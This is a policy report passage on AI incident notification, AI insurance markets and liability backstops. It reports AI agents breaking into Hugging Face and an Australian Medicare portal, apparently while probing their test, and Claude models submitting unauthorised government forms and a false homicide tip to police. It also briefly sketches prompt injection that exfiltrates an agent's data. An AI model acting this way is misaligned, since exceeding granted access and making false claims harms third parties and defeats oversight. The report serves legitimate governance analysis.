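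OpenAI probably had no duty to report this breach. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived its developer, so the breach does not seem to meet California's definition. The EU rules might have applied because the code lists serious cyber breaches, though it is debatable whether this one was serious.

None of these laws requires a company or an agency to tell a foreign government. California's office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list includes no foreign recipients. The EU will go a little further within its own borders. From December 2027, its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will require companies to report to the authority in the member state where the incident happened.

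The American federal government made its own demand in October, after Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Its Claude models had exploited basic software flaws and submitted forms without authorisation, some of them on government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that one model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier to oversee AI policy, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Anthropic had found these incidents in late September, about two weeks before it disclosed them.

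Officials said that companies now had to notify affected parties, which could include a foreign agency. But the statement did not specify the consequences, and lawyers whom Eastland quotes doubt that existing law is strong enough to back it up. The unit's head, Jay Clayton, is considering a mandatory reporting system, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His recommendations are due within 120 days of the unit's creation, around 1 February 2027.

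Australia plans to place a reporting duty on foreign companies. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting and admitted that reporting was currently voluntary, according to the Czech television report *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (ČT24). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Under these, officials are asked only to consider a reporting duty, with no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). Prime Minister Albanese has also promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could impose large penalties.

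Two of the recommendations may conflict. One is to explore legal protection for companies that report early, and the other is to explore making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its own model. A company's early report could be the best evidence against it in a prosecution, so the protection would have to cover criminal cases to encourage anyone to report. Head Topics reports that the police had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

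### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two presidents also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

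The US-China channel has a different purpose from the Espoo procedure or the Chernobyl convention. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure and asks how one government could convince the other that it was not under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a detonation.

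A phone call to another government helps only if the caller knows what happened. OpenAI took a week to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, an American official who called Beijing that week could not have explained the attack. The official might honestly have said that the United States was checking with its AI companies, but this would have reassured Beijing only if Beijing believed it.

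An alert channel also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. By 12 November 2026, the two governments were still developing a direct channel for serious incidents involving each other's AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, without a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the channel's value would depend on how the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". Countries like Australia are not included in the channel, even though an American AI agent had already broken into an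 Australian government system.

### Whom to warn

A wider agreement on AI warnings could have them sent to every country, to the countries the sender thinks are affected, or to an international body that passes them on.

When a harm can spread by itself, as an engineered virus or a self-copying program can, warning every country avoids having to guess which ones are at risk. But some warnings are also useful to attackers. Suppose a warning describes an unfixed software flaw, and each government that receives it has an independent 1% chance of leaking or using the flaw. The chance that at least one does so is about 86% if all 193 UN members receive the warning, and about 3% if three do. A warning to every country would therefore have to leave out the method of attack and describe only the signs of an intrusion, which makes it less useful to the people repairing the system.

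Warning only the affected countries works when the developer's records show where its agent went. A website's address usually identifies the country, as it did with the Medicare portal. A Kenyan hospital that keeps its records on a rented server in Ireland is harder to assign to one country, and the sender should probably warn the hospital and both governments. This approach also lets whoever holds the records choose whom to warn, so it needs something like Romania's right to an inquiry. A government that found odd traffic on its networks could ask a frontier developer's home country whether an agent was involved, and expect an answer by a fixed date.

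Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak by asking four questions: are its effects serious, is it unusual, could it spread to other countries, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must report the outbreak within another 24 hours. The organisation can also ask a government about rumours from other sources. An AI version of this test would have required a report of the Medicare breach, which was unusual and had already crossed a border, even though the damage was small.

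No international body exists for notifying and consulting other countries about AI harms. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common form for reporting AI incidents in 2025, but China and India are not members. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it may not welcome a similar body for its most valuable industry. A body without the United States or China would not cover most frontier AI developers.

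Until an international duty to notify exists, affected countries can copy Australia and write one into their own law. This works for a government whose market or courts can make a foreign company comply, but less well for a small, poor country. Separate national laws could also impose dozens of different forms and deadlines for one incident while the company's staff are trying to stop it.

Governments could copy the nuclear convention's contact points without waiting for a treaty by publishing an address for AI incidents that staff monitor at all hours. Services Australia had a security centre staffed around the clock by analysts, but OpenAI's email went to a different inbox.

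## Finding out whether insurers will cover and police AI harms

A quick warning can limit the damage an AI system does, but somebody still has to pay for the damage that remains. After a nuclear accident, the operator's insurer pays first, so it has a financial reason to inspect the reactor beforehand. Legislators who want the same arrangement for AI need to know whether insurers will sell the cover and whether it would make developers any safer.

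Even where no law requires insurance, CSIS points out, business customers routinely refuse to work with a supplier that can't prove it has the relevant cover. An activity that insurers won't insure can therefore come close to being forbidden.

### Nine tests of an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published a checklist that insurers still use to judge new risks. The first five of his nine criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk. The next two concern whether it can sell cover on terms that buyers accept, and the last two concern whether society and the law allow such cover.

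| Criterion | What the insurer asks | How generative AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Is the loss an accident? | Usually, unless a company knowingly runs an unsafe system |
| Maximum possible loss | How much could one event cost? | One faulty model could hit thousands of policyholders |
| Average loss | What does a typical claim cost? | Known cases run from CAD 812 to $1.5 billion |
| Loss frequency | How often do claims arise? | Lawsuits are rising fast, but the record covers only a few years |
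| Information asymmetry | Does the buyer know much more than the insurer? | Yes, about which models it runs and how it checks them |
| Premium | Is there a price that covers the claims and still attracts buyers? | Large firms say they would pay, but small ones may not afford it |
| Cover limits | Is the most the policy pays enough to be useful? | Specialist AI policies stop at about $25 million to $50 million |
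| Public policy | Would cover reward conduct that society condemns? | Possibly, where a system produces harmful or biased content |
| Legality | May the insurer lawfully pay? | Usually, though not every country lets insurers pay fines |

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the nine criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members run the world's large insurance companies. According to CSIS, they found that it failed three, strained five and passed one. CSIS lists the three failures twice. Both lists include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third failure is loss frequency in one and average loss in the other. Either is plausible, because an insurer needs years of claims to estimate both.

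Information asymmetry causes insurers the most everyday trouble. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market, who reported that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones tends to end up with the careless ones. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and lose $5,000 a year on average, while the other half are careless and lose $25,000. If the insurer charges everyone the average of $15,000, many careful firms will leave rather than pay three times their expected loss. The insurer then loses an average of $10,000 a year on each careless customer until it raises the price to $25,000.

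The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, and Carrier Management (2025) reports that many would pay 10 to 20% more for cover that included generative AI. Heavy users of the technology and firms that had already had a serious AI incident were the keenest.

The problem is worse for the most capable models. In June 2026, the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all, because developers restrict access to the strongest ones and public benchmarks no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

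### A thousand separate losses and one shared fault

Better information would help less with the problem of maximum possible loss. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. Expected claims for the year would be 1,000 × 1% × $1 million, or $10 million.

If the errors are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of about three, so in most years the insurer pays between $7 million and $13 million. European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. There would be about 19 claims in that year, so the insurer needs to hold $19 million.

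Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it costs each of them $1 million. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. A loss with a 1% annual chance happens more often than once in 200 years, so the insurer has to hold the whole $1 billion.

That money comes from premiums and from investors, who want a return for putting theirs at risk. If they want 8% a year, and the insurer has no other business or running costs, the premiums are as follows.

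| | 1,000 unrelated risks | Five models with 200 customers each | One model with 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Money needed from investors | $8 million | $176 million | $917 million |
| Yearly premium per business | $10,700 | $24,100 | $83,300 |

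Few businesses would pay $83,300 to remove an expected loss of $10,000. Spreading the customers over five models helps a lot, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

The rule about the worst year in 200 also leaves out rarer events. If the chance of the shared fault were 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 100, the rule taken literally would not require this insurer to hold any money for it. If the fault occurred, the insurer would still go bankrupt and its customers would not be paid.

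Real losses are less uniform than this, since the same model fault can harm a law firm and a hospital very differently. Insurers also already cover events that hit thousands of policyholders at once, such as hurricanes. They do this by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies that also hold unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in Japan and shipping in the North Sea. A reinsurer could add AI faults to the risks it holds. But it has a century of records showing where hurricanes go, and it can count the houses on the coast. Nobody has an equivalent count of which businesses depend on which model.

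### What the policies now say

American insurers mostly build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI, effective January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, applies to commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures somebody. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal (2026). CG 35 08 does the same for policies on products and completed work, National Law Review reports. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) notes that some insurers exclude AI from the whole general liability policy and others only from the defamation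 part.

Insurers generally have to file such changes with state regulators. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. The most quoted count of exclusions is 2,369 across 49 states, which Bloomberg Law describes as filed by mid-2026. The number appears to come from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives it as the number of exclusions in force by 31 July, out of 4,078 that the company found in state records. Each state has its own records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states is presumably counted 40 times. The figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

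That number may still be small. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and that this is common practice. According to the Journal's report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, AIG and Chubb can choose to use the exclusions later. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law call the rollout "limited" and think policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data loss, which insurers can also invoke against an AI claim.

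Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this would let the insurer refuse a claim because the injured person's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. Most office software now includes some AI, so businesses could find it hard to show that a loss had no connection with AI.

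A business has silent cover when its policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors from insurers, brokers and AI companies estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from silent cover (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells dedicated AI cover, so it gains if businesses distrust their existing policies. Aon's 90% figure in the Journal's report may not independently support the estimate, because an Aon executive co-wrote the AIUC study.

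Silent cover can be good for policyholders, because a traditional policy that covers negligence in general also covers careless use of a chatbot unless the wording excludes it. But some losses don't fit the older wording. After the July intrusions, security chiefs advised one another to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent's misuse of its access.

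CSIS also reproduces a chart, which the Geneva Association adapted from Aon's work, that sets 14 AI risks against eight ordinary types of business insurance. It lists 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. The chart makes the gap look larger than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. Cover for bodily injury and property damage, which matter most in industrial accidents, is still available under general and product liability policies, at least from insurers that haven't adopted the January form. Cyber policies still cover AI-related privacy breaches. But some AI risks are excluded from all eight types.

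In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that leaving AI out would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer insists on the exclusions. Marsh has a financial interest here, since brokers earn money by placing cover, but it handles so much business that insurers can't easily ignore it. Studer accepted that agents acting on their own create new exposures that the industry has yet to work out. ISO was already drafting exclusions for agents by 10 July, the day before the Hugging Face intrusion began.

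### How much cover money can buy

Several insurers now sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018, with a limit of $50 million. It pays if a system misses a target agreed with the customer, such as the share of fraudulent payments it must catch. Armilla, with backing from the Lloyd's market, covers AI errors and regulatory violations up to $25 million, and AIUC offers cover up to $50 million. In June 2026 the London insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its ordinary products.

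Buyers also need to read these policies closely. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out every large language model. AXA XL's version covers companies that run their own generative models but not the many more that use somebody else's.

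An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it is bound by the terms its customer agreed to with that party. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a business that spends $200,000 a year on the service suffers a $5 million loss, its insurer can recover at most $200,000, except where OpenAI has promised more, as it does for copyright claims. The insurer therefore has to set premiums that cover the faults of a company it has never inspected.

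AI developers face the largest gap in cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, and well under the $1 billion at which California classes property damage as catastrophic. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

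Anthropic made a similar admission to investors in October 2026. Its prospectus, as quoted by National Law Review, warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that Anthropic may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price or at all. This is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal letter, but it agrees with what insurers and brokers say.

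*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most specific estimates, based on Trout's conversations with insurers. A few insurers might offer one developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks, at a yearly price of about 6 to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects no offers much above $500 million. AIUC's study describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe AI event causes direct losses of about $100 billion. OpenAI's reported cover would pay 0.3% of those losses.

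### Uninsurable, or not yet priced

An exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't want a risk on a particular policy, but the risk may still be insurable. Leung and colleagues make this point with their 55-by-26 matrix of AI threats and insurance products. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources. In 969, insurers had taken no visible position or the product had nothing to do with the threat. Of the remaining 461, the coders marked 243 as claimed cover, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

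About 53% of the visible positions are offers of cover. This figure isn't directly comparable with Aon's chart, which looks much less favorable, because 14 of the 26 items in the matrix are products made for AI, while Aon's chart covers only ordinary business insurance. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if a product page merely named it, so they describe their total as an upper bound. Their count gives a $1 million policy the same weight as a $50 million one.

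The matrix is most useful where one company sells coverage that another excludes. For example, Armilla covers false statements by chatbots, which W.R. Berkley's broad wording would exclude. This risk is clearly insurable. The hard cases are those where more claims data wouldn't help. Leung and colleagues found three, each with a different cause.

The first is an AI agent that can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. Attackers can hide instructions in that material to make the agent hand over the data, so a loss is almost inevitable. The remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, after which ordinary insurance may be possible. The second is companies lying about what their AI can do, a much older problem because liability insurance has never covered deliberate deceit. The third is the failure of a widely used model. Leung and colleagues found no public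 product that covers the accumulated losses across many insurers' customers.

Even that risk is partly insurable. Almost any loss is, if the policy pays little enough, and an insurer that promises at most $50 million doesn't need to know whether the total would be $1 billion or $1 trillion. Calling a risk "uninsurable" therefore means very little without stating an amount of cover. Insurability also depends on how willing insurers are to accept a risk. A government can order them to accept it, though that doesn't make the risk smaller. In March 2026 the Chinese government told its insurers to develop products for AI and other favoured industries, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

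The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will eventually learn to price single errors by one company's AI system. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and low limits, and other policies began to exclude cyber losses. Separate cyber insurance became routine only after roughly 20 years and several very large data breaches. AI has an advantage here, as Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, because an insurer can attack a model at little expense to see how it fails, which it can't do to a working reactor. But a model that replaces the tested one after a few months may fail differently, so old claims are a poor guide to new ones.

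An insurer could not promise to cover all the losses from an engineered pandemic, however much claims data it had, because they could exceed the assets of the whole insurance industry. Insurers would still pay part of the cost without having meant to insure AI, because life insurance generally covers death from disease, wherever the disease came from. Trout found that insurers had priced pandemics fairly well in life insurance but very badly in policies that cover businesses' lost income. They had thought carefully about a deadly virus but very little about governments ordering businesses to close.

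### When an insurer makes its customer safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that an insurer reduces harm overall only if the company's incentives were poor before it bought insurance and the insurer then does enough to correct them. He works for AIUC, which stands to profit from the idea, though he says it did not fund the research.

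Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $3 million a year and cut its expected damages by $5 million.

- An uninsured developer that could pay its damages in full adopts the measure and saves $2 million.
- A fully insured developer whose insurer can't see the measure skips it, because all the savings would go to the insurer.
- An uninsured developer that could pay only a tenth of the damages skips it too, because it would save only $500,000.
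- A developer whose insurer checks the measure and cuts the premium by $4 million adopts it and saves $1 million, and the insurer gains $1 million as well.

Insurance helped the company that couldn't have paid damages, but made things worse for the one that could. Trout found little sign that the biggest AI developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court could award) on ordinary claims, but he accepts that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them. He thinks other pressures distort their decisions more. They are racing for a market that may have few winners, their competitors benefit from any safety research they publish, and their founders tend to be optimists.

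Industrial experience offers some support for the idea that insurers can police harms. Michigan once covered leaks from underground fuel tanks through a state fund that charged owners about the same regardless of their tanks' condition. After the state moved owners to private insurers, who charged more for old and badly equipped tanks, leaks fell by about a fifth, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators for harm to the public, employs engineers who inspect the plants and adjust premiums to what they find. Trout adds that in the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. But he concedes that Three Mile Island had this insurance when its reactor partly melted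 in 1979.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied its record in 2025. According to CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced the answers inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms so routinely that they may have helped finance the criminals. In CSIS's words, they "priced risk without disciplining it". Trout reports a worse practice from the same research. After a break-in, insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the victim company to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal risk, but the company did not learn how the attacker got in.

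Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved, and that many now scan their customers' networks continuously and require basics such as a second step at login. He adds that even crude pricing helps somewhat, because if premiums rise with the size of a company's operations, whatever precautions it takes, growth costs more and a reckless race slows a little. He and the two sceptics agree that insurers need standard data on incidents, which governments would have to require.

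The scanning argument is weaker for developers than for their customers. An insurer can test a public chatbot from outside, much as it scans a company's website. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal from inside OpenAI's research systems. To detect this, an insurer would have needed someone on site or access to the logs, which OpenAI was slow to read.

Small policy limits are a further problem, because an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above the most it will pay. If a developer has a $50 million policy, its insurer would pay the same $50 million for a covered accident that causes $100 million in damage as for one that causes $10 billion.

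| | Chance per year | Total damage | Expected cost to the insurer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1 in 10 | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Disaster | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $0.5 million | $100 million |

The insurer would put ten times as much effort into preventing the ordinary accident, although the expected harm from the disaster is 20 times as large. Trout would therefore prefer a law that makes only the leading developers buy cover, for at least about $2 billion, against specified catastrophes such as an attack on critical infrastructure or help with a biological weapon. They could not use a "captive", an insurance company that they own, because a subsidiary is unlikely to discipline its parent. At 6 to 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

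But he estimates that ordinary insurers wouldn't sell that much coverage. The rule would therefore depend on a new insurer, either owned by the developers or formed by insurers under government pressure. Until one exists, insurers sell almost no coverage in the part of the market where his theory predicts they would police best.

Insurers have more chance of influencing the businesses that use AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI system for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, AIUC ties its cover to an audit, and underwriters at Beazley ask standard questions about how a customer governs its AI. It is too early to say whether these checks reduce losses or only add paperwork, as much of cyber underwriting did. If insurers had to share their claims data, a regulator could find out by comparing businesses that passed an audit with similar ones that didn't.

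David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, has suggested that insurers could also discipline developers through the policies that protect directors and executives from personal liability. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, AI companies are supposed to report safety problems internally. Sacks proposed that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny the executives cover. Executives who knew they could lose their own assets might act quickly on a warning, but they might also discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

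## Paying for losses larger than insurers will cover

An insurance policy pays up to its limit, and beyond that victims depend on whatever the company responsible still owns. When those assets run out, the money can only come from other companies in the industry or from taxpayers. Governments already run schemes that draw on these sources for reactor accidents and terrorist attacks, and most proposals for covering AI catastrophes borrow from them.

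### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A court could award the victims the full amount, but they would collect at most a tenth of it because the company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the rest. The accident costs society an expected $100 million a year, but the owners expect to lose only $10 million, so they would turn down a safety measure that removed the risk for $20 million a year.

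A company's value before an accident also overstates what it could pay afterwards. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi reactors, lost about 90% of its stock-market value within three months of the accident there in March 2011. A frontier AI developer might have even less to sell, since much of its value lies in its models, which a government might forbid anyone to use.

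### Price-Anderson, layer by layer

In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for at most $60 million, and electricity companies would not build on those terms. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. According to the NRC, the act aimed to ensure there was money for the public after an accident and to remove a barrier to private investment. At first the government promised up to $500 million on top of the insurance. Congress later shifted that obligation to the reactor owners.

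The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who pays now:

1. The damaged plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. Every site with a large reactor has to carry that much, the most that insurers offer.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments, known as retrospective premiums, could raise $15 billion.
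3. If that isn't enough, a 5% surcharge on the premiums brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that cap.
4. Congress decides whether to pay anything more.

A nuclear site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for the first layer of insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about 0.2% of the layer's limit, whereas insurers have suggested charging 6 to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover.

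Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each owner to show every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or accounts showing it could raise the cash within three months. If an owner still doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and move to suspend its licence. Owners pay at most about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden large bill, but victims could wait a long time for compensation.

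In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. At Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers had cash available for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million then available in the first layer, and no American accident has needed the second layer.

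All property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. The AI exclusions insurers began adopting in 2026 look similar, but no scheme exists to pay the claims they exclude.

For the last layer, the act only commits Congress to consider further relief, and it doesn't say where the money would come from. CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind the two private layers, which suggests a firmer commitment than the act makes.

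### Fukushima and the limits of unlimited liability

Japanese law made TEPCO liable for a nuclear accident without limit and without proof of fault, and required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi site. The private policy excluded tsunamis, so the government paid the ¥120 billion under a separate contract. TEPCO has since paid out more than ¥10 trillion, over 80 times that amount.

TEPCO didn't have enough money to pay for the damage from the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2011 the Japanese parliament set up a public body that passes state-backed funds to TEPCO and recovers them over decades from TEPCO and the other reactor owners. The next year the government put ¥1 trillion into the company and took control of it. Shareholders also sued the former managers on TEPCO's behalf, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they were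 expected to have. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident like Fukushima, with three reactors failing at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of the more than $90 billion of damage to the public reported in Japan. The second layer would also fall due when reactor owners could be losing income. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, at least temporarily, so the owners helping to pay for the accident were earning nothing from their own plants.

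### Terrorism backstops

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the American economy about $150 billion in today's money, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Deaths and destroyed property made up about $56 billion of that, and much of the rest came from people and companies doing less business. Insurers made the slump worse by excluding terrorism from their policies. Banks wouldn't lend on buildings that nobody would insure, so big construction projects halted.

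The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the Treasury to sharing insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Under the 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the types of insurance the act covers. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% of the losses and the insurer 20%. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The Treasury would pay $400 million. The programme applies only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year, and it stops once they reach $100 billion.

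Britain had acted earlier, after Irish Republican Army bombs in London's financial district in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the market. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual company that the insurers own. Insurers pay Pool Re to take over their terrorism risk, and it has built up a fund of several billion pounds. The British Treasury has promised, for a fee, to lend Pool Re whatever the fund can't cover, but Pool Re has never had to borrow.

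The American Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can later recover money through a surcharge on policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the American programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

Both programmes now cover some cyberattacks, as CSIS points out, so there is a precedent for adapting a backstop to a digital risk. But the American act covers only attacks by people who are trying to coerce the public or the government. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not people and were apparently trying to find out how their test worked, so the Treasury would pay nothing under the act even if a similar escape did $50 billion of damage.

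### Whether a cap subsidises the hazard

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that reactor owners keep the profits while others bear the losses from the worst accidents. This subsidy is worth roughly the yearly chance of an accident whose damage exceeds the liability cap, multiplied by the average damage above the cap. If such accidents did $100 billion of damage above the cap and happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the subsidy would be worth $1 million per reactor a year. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate, 1 in 10,000, would raise the subsidy to $10 million.

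Published estimates of the subsidy vary even more. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the highest estimate comes to about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and the lowest to less than a hundredth of a cent.

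Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that bankruptcy already limits how much a company pays. Trout argues that if the law sets a liability cap well above what the company could pay, and requires it to insure up to that cap, the company is accountable for more damage than it otherwise would be.

The reply is sound for a small company that owns one reactor, which could never have paid $16 billion. But the cap does protect the largest American reactor owners, because they are now worth several times that. AI developers vary even more in wealth. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars and could pay far more than any cap that insurers would accept, while the same cap might be far above everything a start-up owns.

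Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. But a legislature might want developers to train fewer models that could cause a $200 billion accident.

### A nuclear-style rule for AI developers

Trout proposes a special liability rule for "critical AI occurrences," events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure, the use of a weapon such as a virus, or the target, such as a power grid. The model's developer would be liable up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and victims could sue nobody else. The developer could still defend itself by showing that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

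Sending every claim to one party, which nuclear lawyers call channelling, means only one company in the chain needs cover. If victims could also sue the cloud provider, the software supplier and the customer, each would need its own policy for the same disaster, and insurers would have to set aside money for it several times over. Trout chooses the developer as that party because it knows the most about the model and can do the most to make it safe.

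The insurance would be compulsory, as in his later work. Besides the judgment-proof problem, his main reason is a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's highest bidder to have overestimated the prize. Suppose ten companies each guess how dangerous a new model would be, and some guess too low. Those companies will build fastest, so the industry's leaders will tend to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. With a premium, they have to pay before any accident, based on somebody else's estimate of the danger.

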